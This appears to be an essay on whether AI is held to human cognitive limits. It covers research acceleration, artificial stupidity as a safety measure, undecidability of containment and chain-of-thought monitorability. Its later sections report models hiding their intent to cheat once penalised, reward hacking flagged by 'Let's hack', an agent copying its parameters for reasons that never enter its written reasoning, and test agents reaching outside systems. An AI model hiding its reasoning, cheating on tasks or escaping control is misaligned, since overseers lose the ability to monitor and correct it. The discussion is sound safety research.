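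Deutsch can answer that people acquire better programs all the time. Someone who has learned algebra can solve problems that cleverer people with the same kind of brain could not solve before it was invented. This answer works as long as a human brain can hold the better method, whether a person or a machine finds it.

A recent proof gives him some support. An OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about the distances between points. No mathematician had found the proof, but according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it was 18 pages long, which is short enough for mathematicians to read. So a machine can make discoveries that people have not made but can still understand. This may not hold for longer proofs, and being able to follow a discovery afterwards is little help to someone competing with the discoverer.

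### People with tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether the brain's limits are the limits of what people can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they observe that our power over our surroundings comes from technology. Our brains are much like those of people who lived thousands of years ago, but we can do vastly more. An AI system should therefore be compared with a person who has instruments, software, colleagues and other AI systems, since it would have to outdo such a person.

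Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many tasks leave little room above human skill. Chess leaves a lot, because a program can examine far more lines of play than any person can. Election forecasting leaves less, because the result depends partly on events that nobody can foresee. Suppose that trained forecasters call 80 per cent of close races correctly and that chance events keep anyone from exceeding 83 per cent. A forecaster with unlimited intelligence could then do at most three percentage points better. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better at forecasting events such as elections than trained people, particularly people working in teams with simple tools.

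I would expect both points to hold for some tasks and fail for others, and chess and mathematics are where they fail most clearly.

For some years after computers overtook the world chess champion, a player working with a program could beat a program alone, but today's programs gain little from human help. In mathematics, there is plenty of room to exceed human skill. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's catalogue of Erdős's problems lists 1,217, of which Epoch AI counted 652 as unsolved in September 2026. Even in forecasting, nobody can know in advance how much improvement is possible, because a failure to improve might mean only that no one has found the right method.

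The argument works well against anyone who compares AI with an unaided person. It works less well against the worry that AI tools will end up doing nearly all the work, because the person using them would then add little to what the machine could do alone.

### When experiments set the pace

Many projects spend a lot of their time waiting for cells to grow, patients to recover or AI models to train. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 of experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.8 days, but the experiments still take 20. The whole project takes 20.8 days, so it is about 4.8 times as fast. In general, if thinking makes up a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

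$S = \dfrac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers with several processors in 1967.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

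The objection is strong for drug trials and weak for pure mathematics, where almost all the work is thinking. It also assumes that a faster mind would run the same experiments in the same order. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, and if it could halve the 20 days they take, the project would be 9.3 times as fast. A larger group could run experiments side by side if it had the equipment. So the limit of 5 applies only to gains from faster thinking, and a machine could exceed it by thinking better or by working as part of a larger group.

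AI research is a good test, because researchers need computation to try out their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$

where $L$ is research labour, human or artificial, and $C$ is the computation available for experiments. If labour grows a hundredfold and computation stays the same, progress becomes about 12.6 times as fast. This formula has no ceiling, because it assumes that researchers can always use more thought, for example to plan each experiment more carefully. The returns do shrink, however, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour.

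The amount of code a company writes is some evidence about how strict the bottleneck is. Thomas Kwa examined what an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implied about the speed of its research, and a commenter worked out the case of a strict bottleneck, in which every result needs an hour of coding and an hour of other work. If coding takes no time, each result still takes an hour, so researchers get twice as many results and write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the bottleneck is looser than this or that much of the extra code was of little use.

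The pace of the research itself has recently become easier to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reported that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for such a doubling. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models, so the two statements don't strictly conflict.

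Between those dates METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of 11 weeks spent with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that since October 2025 the models' benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

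Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If labour had really grown that much, Greenblatt's formula would predict a pace 3.9 times the old one even with no extra computation, about double what METR measured. AI may have sped up only about half of the work, in which case Amdahl's law would predict a pace 1.9 times the old one. Or the staff may have overestimated, as people often do when rating their own productivity. On any of these explanations, much of the gain that people perceive in their own work does not show up in the finished model.

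METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Tadepalli objects that computation for experiments is separate from training computation. A company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy more of it, and when he accounts for this, AI's share falls below half. Yet METR saw no convincing evidence that experiment computation or anything else would become a serious bottleneck within 12 months, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both could be right, because a company with enough money can avoid a shortage of experiments, in which case part of its acceleration comes from the money.

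### Where the successes of 2026 came from

An impressive feat of AI speed in 2026 depended mostly on how many copies worked at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies working at the peak. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which would make the copies about 33 times as fast in calendar time.

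Suppose an engineer works 230 eight-hour days a year. Three engineers then work about 5,500 hours in a year, while 64 copies running around the clock for 11 days work about 16,900. If Sumner's estimate is right, each copy did about a third as much work per hour as an engineer would have, or somewhat more, since fewer than 64 were running at times. The job finished quickly because many copies worked on it continuously. A single copy can write code much faster than a person, but two others reviewed each change, another applied the corrections, and the code then went through many rounds of testing.

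The task was also unusually easy to divide, because it came in 1,448 files and Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks that would work on the new version. But within minutes of the full run starting, Sumner's copies were running commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work, and he had to forbid those commands. Bostrom had expected a group of identical programs with a common goal to avoid the coordination problems of human groups. The copies shared knowledge through two written guides, much as a human team would, and did not pool changes to their parameters as in Hinton's account. The new version had 19 known regressions, or things that had stopped working, and Sumner says the team has fixed them all.

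Mathematics provides better evidence of quality. Bloom chose 68 of the most significant and difficult Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, and Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. One of its solutions took 16 hours. At 30 times the speed of human speech, that equals 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, and mathematicians have often spent longer than that on an open problem. So either speed does not fully explain the solution or hardly anyone had seriously tried this problem.

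In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more problems, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, compared with about $20,000 on the original run. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, produced no solutions.

The score of two also understates what AI can do. Each model had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which can be an enormous job. The 18-page proof about distances became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A list of solutions doesn't show how many attempts failed, so it is hard to tell how much of this rise came from better thinking and how much from more computation.

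Quality was most clearly lacking in open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

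Each agent finished with time to spare and more than half of its budget unspent, having given up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. A faster agent would have produced the same bad paper sooner, and extra copies with the same judgement would probably have produced more bad papers.

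Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written what they were reading. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the researchers, and the result suits their view. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failure was not peculiar to one model. The machines had a test suite for Bun and a proof checker for the Erdős problems, so they could detect failed attempts themselves and try again. No program can check whether a research question has a worthwhile answer, and the agents judged this poorly.

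## Holding a machine to human limits as a safety measure

If a machine could become dangerous by exceeding the brain's limits, one precaution is to build those limits into it. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) call a machine *artificially stupid* at a task if its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. They survey the limits of human memory, processing and speed, and recommend giving an AGI similar ones so that it could not far exceed people.

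Designers already make machines imitate human limits for reasons other than safety. Enemies in video games miss their first shot so that the player can see where it came from, and Google's telephone assistant Duplex says "uh" to sound more natural. But a game enemy programmed to miss could still aim perfectly. For safety, designers have to remove the ability itself, because a machine that keeps it can use it later.

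### The proposed limits

In *Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) count one bit per synapse and estimate the brain's storage at 10^14 to 10^15 bits. They recommend giving a machine far less, since it might store knowledge more compactly than a brain does. They describe more than 10 "Gb" of storage as unsafe because English Wikipedia takes up about 12 when compressed, and they think a machine that held all of it would be qualitatively superintelligent. They don't make clear whether they mean gigabits or gigabytes, but the comparison with Wikipedia makes sense only in gigabytes. Ten gigabytes is 8 × 10^10 bits, less than a thousandth of their estimate for the brain.

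For working memory, they proposed two or three *pointers* of 64 bits each. A pointer is an address that tells the machine where in its long-term store to find something. They would also add delays, since people need up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image and take longer to choose when there are more options. By Hick's law, the time to choose among $n$ equally likely options is roughly

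$T = a + b \log_2 n$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants measured by experiment. If a machine's added delay followed the second term, choosing among 64 options would take three times as long as choosing among 4.

They would cap a machine's computing speed at the brain's, which they put at 10^17 operations per second at most, following Bostrom. But they admit that this isn't enough. Evolution fitted the brain to particular tasks, and it may not use its operations efficiently, so a better-designed machine could do more with the same number. They also accept that a machine with limited hardware could still be a quality superintelligence, and that it might buy more computing power online.

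Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore added limits in software. The machine must not rewrite its own code, and its designers should give it some human biases. One is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. This is supposed to stop the machine from successfully planning a takeover, but people with this bias still finish many of their projects, though late. Another is confirmation bias, which would strengthen the machine's belief that it should help people, but would equally strengthen a belief that it shouldn't. They also reason that a machine of at most human intelligence couldn't persuade people to change its code, although people of ordinary intelligence regularly persuade others to do things.

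Even listing human limits completely would be at least as hard as building a machine that can imitate a person. A program with an exact list of which questions a person can answer in a given time, and with which mistakes, could use it to pass Turing's test.

### Trying the limits on current models

Language models make it possible to check some of these numbers. At 8 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 8 × 10^12 bits, or about 10^13. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 1.6 trillion parameters but stores most of them at 4 bits, for a similar total. This is between a tenth and a hundredth of Trazzi and Yampolskiy's figure for the brain. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro outscores OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests. It also does well on graduate-level science questions that most people could not answer, so a model that stores less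 than a brain is evidently not always less able than a person.

That result depends on a shaky estimate of the brain's storage. If Turing was right to lean towards 10^10 bits, V4-Pro stores about a thousand times more than a brain. The 10-gigabyte ceiling is a better test because it doesn't depend on knowing how much the brain stores. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a model with 16 billion parameters, which would fit in 8 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The model averages 76.7 on standard benchmarks, which usually include exam questions from many subjects. Compressing a model this far tends to reduce its accuracy somewhat, but a model under the ceiling can still have wide knowledge. If Trazzi and Yampolskiy meant gigabits, only about 2.5 billion parameters would fit.

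Any fixed limit also allows more capable models as training methods improve. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on a broad set of exam questions. At 4 bits per parameter, that performance needed 35 gigabytes in 2023 and needs 3.5 gigabytes in 2026, so a 10-gigabyte limit would have ruled it out in 2023 but would now allow it.

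Storage limits how many obscure facts a model can know. For example, a model can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store the year, which takes about 9 bits if there are 500 possible years. Li tested models on 1,400 mostly obscure questions and found that larger models reliably answered more of them, while newer models of the same size did no better than older ones. Experiments suggest that each parameter can hold 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, however good the training. But a machine that can search the web doesn't need to store such facts. Access to many facts is also not enough to make someone superintelligent, since most people with a phone can already read all of Wikipedia.

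A cap on operations at the brain's rate would make no difference to V4-Pro. The model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so a token takes about 10^11 FLOP, excluding the work of looking back over a long text. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Kimi K3, a model close to the best available, was the slowest of those compared, at 32.9 tokens a second. At that speed, V4-Pro would perform about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The proposed ceiling of 10^17 FLOP/s is about 30,000 times that rate, and even Carlsmith's lowest estimate for the brain is about three times that rate.

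A much lower cap would slow the model, but developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer operations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, in DeepSeek's internal tests, a new base model performed about as well as V4-Pro's while using far fewer parameters per token. A smaller model can also make up for doing less computation per token by generating more tokens. V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, did about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning with a larger thinking budget, though it did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. A limit on the total computation for each task would be harder to get around than a limit on the rate. Jev, the model that had to answer in a single pass, did much worse on questions that needed intermediate steps.

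Delaying a model's output would not change its answers, but it could give an operator time to step in, which is useful when a machine controls something that moves quickly. Kimi K3 writes about 25 words a second, ten times as fast as a person speaks. Slowed to the speed of speech, it would take 50 minutes instead of five to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. But ten slowed copies could together write as much as one fast model, so a delay restricts total output only if the operator also restricts the number of copies.

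The limit of two or three pointers in working memory would mainly make a machine slower, perhaps enormously so, although it looks by far the most drastic limit because V4-Pro can take in a million tokens at once. The machine could write intermediate results to its long-term store and read them back, like McCulloch and Pitts's net with its tape. The limit would stop it from solving a problem only if it ran out of storage or time.

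Of these measures, limits on total steps, copies, and access to outside information and computers restrict a current model most. Limiting its storage or operations per second to match the brain's restricts it very little. An operator could set the useful limits according to the task, without measurements of the brain.

### Why no program can check every other program

A weaker machine may still be harmful, so an overseer might want to know what it will do before letting it act. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can predict this for every possible machine. The proof relies on the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever.

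Turing showed in the 1930s that no program solves the halting problem in every case. If one did, a programmer could write a second program that applies the first to the second's own code and does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from stopping to harm:

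1. Suppose that a checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, always finishes and always decides correctly whether program $R$ with input $D$ will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ with any input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if $T$ stops, and otherwise never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops. Since no program can do this for every $T$ and $I$, the checker cannot exist.

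Mathematicians have tried since 1742 to settle whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let $T$ be a program that tests these even numbers one by one and stops if it finds an exception. Now consider a second program that runs $T$ and, if $T$ stops, does something harmful. A checker that could always tell whether a program is harmful would have to settle the question about primes to judge this one.

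The proof is valid, but it applies to a real AI system only if several premises hold. There must be an exact definition of harm, which nobody has given. The machine must be able to run any program on any input, and some action available to it must harm people in a finite time. Above all, the checker must be right every time, and the control system must stop every harmful program while letting every harmless one run.

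### Choosing programs that people can analyse

The proof does not depend on the machine being intelligent. The program in step 2 could be a few lines long, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that nobody can formally guarantee the safety of ordinary smartphone apps either. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is also pessimistic about containing powerful systems, observes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs.

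The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge developed this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can't analyse every program, but they can analyse many particular ones, especially those they write to be analysed. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Designers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

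Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide for an arbitrary AI model whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs are acceptable given its inputs. They propose that designers instead build systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and require every run to stop after finitely many steps. The system's construction would then guarantee its alignment, so designers would not need to test an unknown system afterwards.

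An overseer can also avoid the theorem by blocking every program that no one has proved safe by a certain deadline. This rule will mistakenly stop many harmless programs, but it lets no harmful one through as long as the proofs are sound. Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, worried that an operator might not know whether a checker was still working or had already stopped the AI. The deadline removes that uncertainty, because any program not proved safe by then is blocked.

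Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods work only for narrow classes of programs, such as train schedulers. A superintelligent machine would take the state of the world as its input, and they think the problems people would want it for, such as epidemics and climate change, make such restrictions impossible. CSER answers that even hard problems are not arbitrary. They disagree about how useful a system can be while people can still analyse it, which computability theory doesn't settle.

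### What remains difficult for finite machines

The halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, within $2^n$ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. Someone with enough time could therefore always find out whether it stops.

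Checking every possible state of a machine's memory is possible in principle, but no one has enough time to do it. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For 8 gigabytes, the number of states has about 19 billion digits. An overseer therefore has to find some pattern in the program that makes most of the checking unnecessary.

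Even very small programs can lack an obvious pattern. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of *busy beavers*, Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, given a fixed number of internal states. In 1989 two researchers found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. It took until 2024 for others to prove that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. A six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36534 steps.

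Developers can ensure that a language model stops, because it passes each token through a fixed number of layers and they can limit the number of tokens. But that doesn't show what the model will write. An overseer could first run it in a sealed simulation, but the simulation would have to include the people and computers that respond to the model, and if their simulated responses differed from the real ones, the model could act differently.

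Choosing an analyzable program is also harder now than CSER's examples suggest. Engineers can explain code they wrote themselves, but V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters came from training, and nobody can read them as a list of instructions. Developers also routinely let agents write and run programs, as the copies of Claude did when they translated Bun, because much of an agent's usefulness depends on it. So the premise that the machine can run arbitrary programs is close to true of many current agents, but only because developers chose to make it so. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents being tested had reached real outside systems.

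### Whether the argument applies to people

A person with enough paper and time can carry out any program, so someone could work through program $T$ by hand and resolve to commit a crime if it ever stopped. No general procedure could decide which such people would commit the crime. The theorem therefore applies to people as much as to machines, and holding a machine to human limits would not exempt it from the theorem.

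In Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca said that people could control a superintelligence in some cases but not all, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy contrast artificial stupidity with another approach, which holds that anyone or anything able to create new explanations is unpredictable, however intelligent. On that view, reducing a machine's intelligence to the human level would make it no more predictable than a person.

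A bank can't prove that a clerk is honest, so it checks references, limits what each clerk can sign for and audits the accounts. These precautions sometimes fail, but the bank usually survives because a dishonest clerk works at human speed and can't copy himself. Misjudging a machine could do much more damage if the machine is fast, has many copies and has access to many systems. Limits on speed, copies and access can reduce that damage, although they can't make the machine's behaviour predictable.

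## Working memory, and reading a machine's written reasoning

An overseer who can't predict what a machine will do may still be able to watch it work, because language models write out much of their reasoning. Some safety researchers argue that models have to do this on hard problems, because they can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. These researchers compare the written text to human working memory, the small store that holds information while a person is using it.

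### How much a person can hold in mind

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it. Most adults can repeat about seven items. The number varies much less from one type of item to another than the amount of information does. People can repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, or about five short words, which carry about 50 bits if they come from a list of a thousand. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of *chunks*, which are things the person already knows as units. This is a problem for Bates, Sims and Jacobs's proposal to describe all mental limits in bits.

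People can learn new chunks. Someone who reads every three binary digits as one number turns 101 111 010 into 5, 7, 2 and has three things to remember instead of nine. Miller described an experimenter, Sidney Smith, who practised such codes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that seven was too high, because people in the older experiments were grouping the items and silently repeating them. When experimenters make both difficult, for example by flashing the items briefly or having participants repeat an irrelevant word, most people keep between three and five chunks, so Cowan put the limit at about four.

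Psychologists still disagree about the cause of this limit. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) describes one theory, the executive attention hypothesis, which attributes the limit to attention rather than to storage specifically. In this theory, people have to use attention to keep some information active and suppress the rest, and they can do only so much of this at once.

The n-back task tests both storage and attention. A participant sees a series of letters and says, for each one, whether it matches the letter *n* places earlier. If the letters are B, K, B, R, B and *n* is 2, the third and fifth letters match. The participant has to remember the last two letters in order and drop the older one at every step. Most people do well when *n* is 1 and much worse when it is 3. Researchers often treat the task as a standard measure of working memory, but Thomas Redick and Dakota Lindsey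 pooled many studies in 2013 and found that n-back scores correlated at only about 0.2 with scores on another standard kind of memory test. A bad n-back score may therefore reflect something other than limited working memory, even in people.

### What happens when models take the tests

A language model's context window can hold far more than a person can keep in mind, but it is more like a pile of notes than like working memory. Someone with a thousand pages of notes still has to find the right line. A language model does this with a mechanism called *attention*, which compares the current token with the earlier ones and draws most on those that seem relevant. The text in the window doesn't fade, but the model can draw on the wrong part of it.

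The first n-back tests of language models seemed to show a limit like the human one. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* reported that the 2023 chatbot did worse as *n* rose from 1 to 3 on several versions of the task. But it still had all the letters in its context window, so it can't have done worse because it had lost them.

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) offered a simpler explanation. The weakest models it tested made the errors expected of a system using a different *n*. A model that compares each letter with the one two places back, when the instructions said three, will give many wrong answers even if it remembers everything. Middling models, including the GPT-3.5 behind the original result, tended to start with the right task and drift into another as their errors accumulated. The best model tried every version from 1-back to 10-back, and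 its results showed signs that it had understood the task. These models are old, and the results are now mainly a warning that a low score counts as evidence of a memory limit only after the experimenter has ruled out a misunderstanding.

Outdated information causes a more persistent problem. Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when something a person learned earlier disrupts recall of something learned later, as when someone who has moved house gives their old address. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models for it by feeding them a stream of updates to the same few entries and asking only for the latest values. Suppose a parcel is in Leeds, then York, then Hull, and the question is where it is now. The answer is near the end of the text, but accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of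 percentage points. The wrong answers tended to be older values, and telling the models to ignore earlier entries helped only a little.

Jev, the 2026 model that answers in a single pass, also did much worse when the answer depended on many successive updates. But Jev can't write down intermediate steps before answering, so its errors don't show how often a model that can write them down would fail.

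Another group of tests concerns *binding*, or keeping track of which features belong to which object. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same list of features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. If the two pictures are equally likely, telling them apart takes exactly one bit of information, and the list provides none of it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses this idea to measure how much information a model's internal activity carries about which objects are present, separately from information about the features alone. According to the paper, AI models that process images are still markedly worse at binding than the brain, especially when the objects are crowded together or share features.

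### Whether similar failures have a similar cause

People make binding errors too. In 1982 experiments by Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt, participants who glimpsed several coloured letters while attending to something else sometimes reported seeing a letter in another letter's colour. The usual explanation is that people bind features by attending to objects one at a time, and make mistakes when they don't have time to.

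As with Centaur, matching human errors doesn't by itself show that a model works the way people do, but researchers can examine its internals to look for the cause of the errors. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that models that handle both pictures and text distinguish objects by giving each an internal index based on its position, and they traced binding errors to failures of this indexing.

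Handling objects one at a time, as people do to avoid binding errors, can also help a model. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, trained such a model to "point" to objects by writing out their coordinates. This eliminated binding errors on the tasks they tested and let the model cope with new combinations of features. The theory of human vision predicted this benefit, so the result is better evidence of a shared cause than similar error rates would be. Objects seem to interfere with one another when either system processes them together. The mechanisms still differ, since a person moves attention around a scene and the model writes numbers.

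The case that people and models fail for the same reason is weaker for memory. People lose items within seconds unless they rehearse them, while a model keeps every token in its window. Competition between similar entries could plausibly cause errors in both, but loss over time can't explain a model's mistakes within its window, and models' n-back errors seem to have come partly from doing the wrong task. Anyone who wants to predict where a model will fail should therefore test it with many similar entries rather than expect it to fail at the human limits of four chunks or seven digits.

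### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The comparison with working memory matters most for safety in an argument from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about forty people from rival AI companies, universities and government. The argument starts with how information moves through a *transformer*, the design behind nearly all leading language models.

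A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token, information moves up the stack, and attention also lets it move from earlier tokens to later ones. It can never move back down, with one exception. The model picks a token at the top, writes it, and takes it in again at the bottom as part of the text. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so any chain of steps that it doesn't write down can pass through at most 96 layers, however long the prompt is. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain grows to

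$96 \times 1{,}000 = 96{,}000\ \text{layers}$

Each token a model writes can carry only a little information, at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits if the model chooses among 100,000 possible tokens. Korbak and colleagues call the written text a form of working memory, because the model stores intermediate results there and uses them in later steps. The text serves much the same purpose as the tape that McCulloch and Pitts added to their net.

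An overseer can read this memory, which is impossible with a person's. The reader is usually another program, because people read too slowly to check everything that models write. This program, called a *monitor*, flags signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought, and the operator can then block the action or examine it more closely. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which the signs were easy to spot, because a model about to cheat or sabotage a task wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in its reasoning.

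They give two possible reasons why such text appears. A model may need to write to solve the problem, or it may merely tend to write because of how its developers trained it. Need is the safer basis for relying on the text, because a model that needs to write can't stop and still solve the problem, while a tendency to write can disappear with the next round of training.

Even where the need is real, the argument assumes that the text means what it appears to mean. Korbak and colleagues think it usually does, because models first learn to write from human text, but they warn that this could change if developers put more training into rewarding correct final answers. The argument also assumes that the most serious harms require long reasoning. They expect this of schemes that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but not of every dangerous action, particularly once people trust AI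 systems with important decisions.

The weakest premise is that the text will contain what an overseer wants to see. A model has to write down whatever results it needs later, but these may look innocent. An agent trying to copy its own parameters to an outside computer might have to write out file sizes and commands, but its reason for copying them could be simple enough to process in a single pass, so it might never appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues accept this possibility and present monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

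Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable by trying to improve it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating. A developer who trains a model to produce clean-looking reasoning may therefore become unable to detect such cheating. Even showing the reasoning to customers could create pressure to tidy it up, which is why Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether companies should publish it.

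Experiments can partly show how often models need to write out their reasoning. Without writing out steps, Jev correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions for which its reference model needed to write them. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses among the given options, but the result suggests that another model can do much of the reasoning one model writes down without writing it.

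### People thinking aloud

Psychologists have long argued over whether to trust what people say about their own thinking. The most influential defence of such reports comes from K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the same Simon who introduced bounded rationality. They argued in 1980, and later in their book *Protocol Analysis*, that people can report what is in their working memory while they are working. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "six tens are sixty, six sevens are forty-two, a hundred and two", and this is good evidence of the steps they took. Ericsson and Simon thought that thinking aloud in this way might slow people down but wouldn't change how they solved the problem. Asking people to explain themselves does change it, because they then have to look for reasons. People also can't report steps that never enter working memory, such as how they recognised a friend's face.

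In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave reasons to distrust people's explanations of their own choices. They laid four identical pairs of stockings in a row and asked shoppers to pick the best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and about 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Asked why, the shoppers talked about the knit or the feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they often give a plausible theory of why someone would make it, rather than a memory of how they made it.

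These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ericsson and Simon defended reports of thoughts people have while solving a problem, and Nisbett and Wilson discredited people's later explanations of what caused their choices. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) accommodate both findings, writing that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. They also cite experiments on choice blindness, in which people pick one of two photographs, receive the other by sleight of hand, and often explain why they preferred the one they were given.

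By this standard, a chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud than to an explanation after the fact, because the model writes it before the answer. When the model needs this text to reach the answer, the text is in one respect better evidence than speech, since a person thinking aloud could usually reach the same answer silently. Researchers can test how much a model uses the text by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning may have contributed little to the answer.

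### Whether models state what influenced them

Experimenters have run something like the stockings test on language models. They add an influence to the prompt, check that it changes the answer, and look for any mention of it in the written reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tried two such influences on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one, the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt was option A. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning justified the wrong answers with arguments about the question itself and almost never mentioned the influence.

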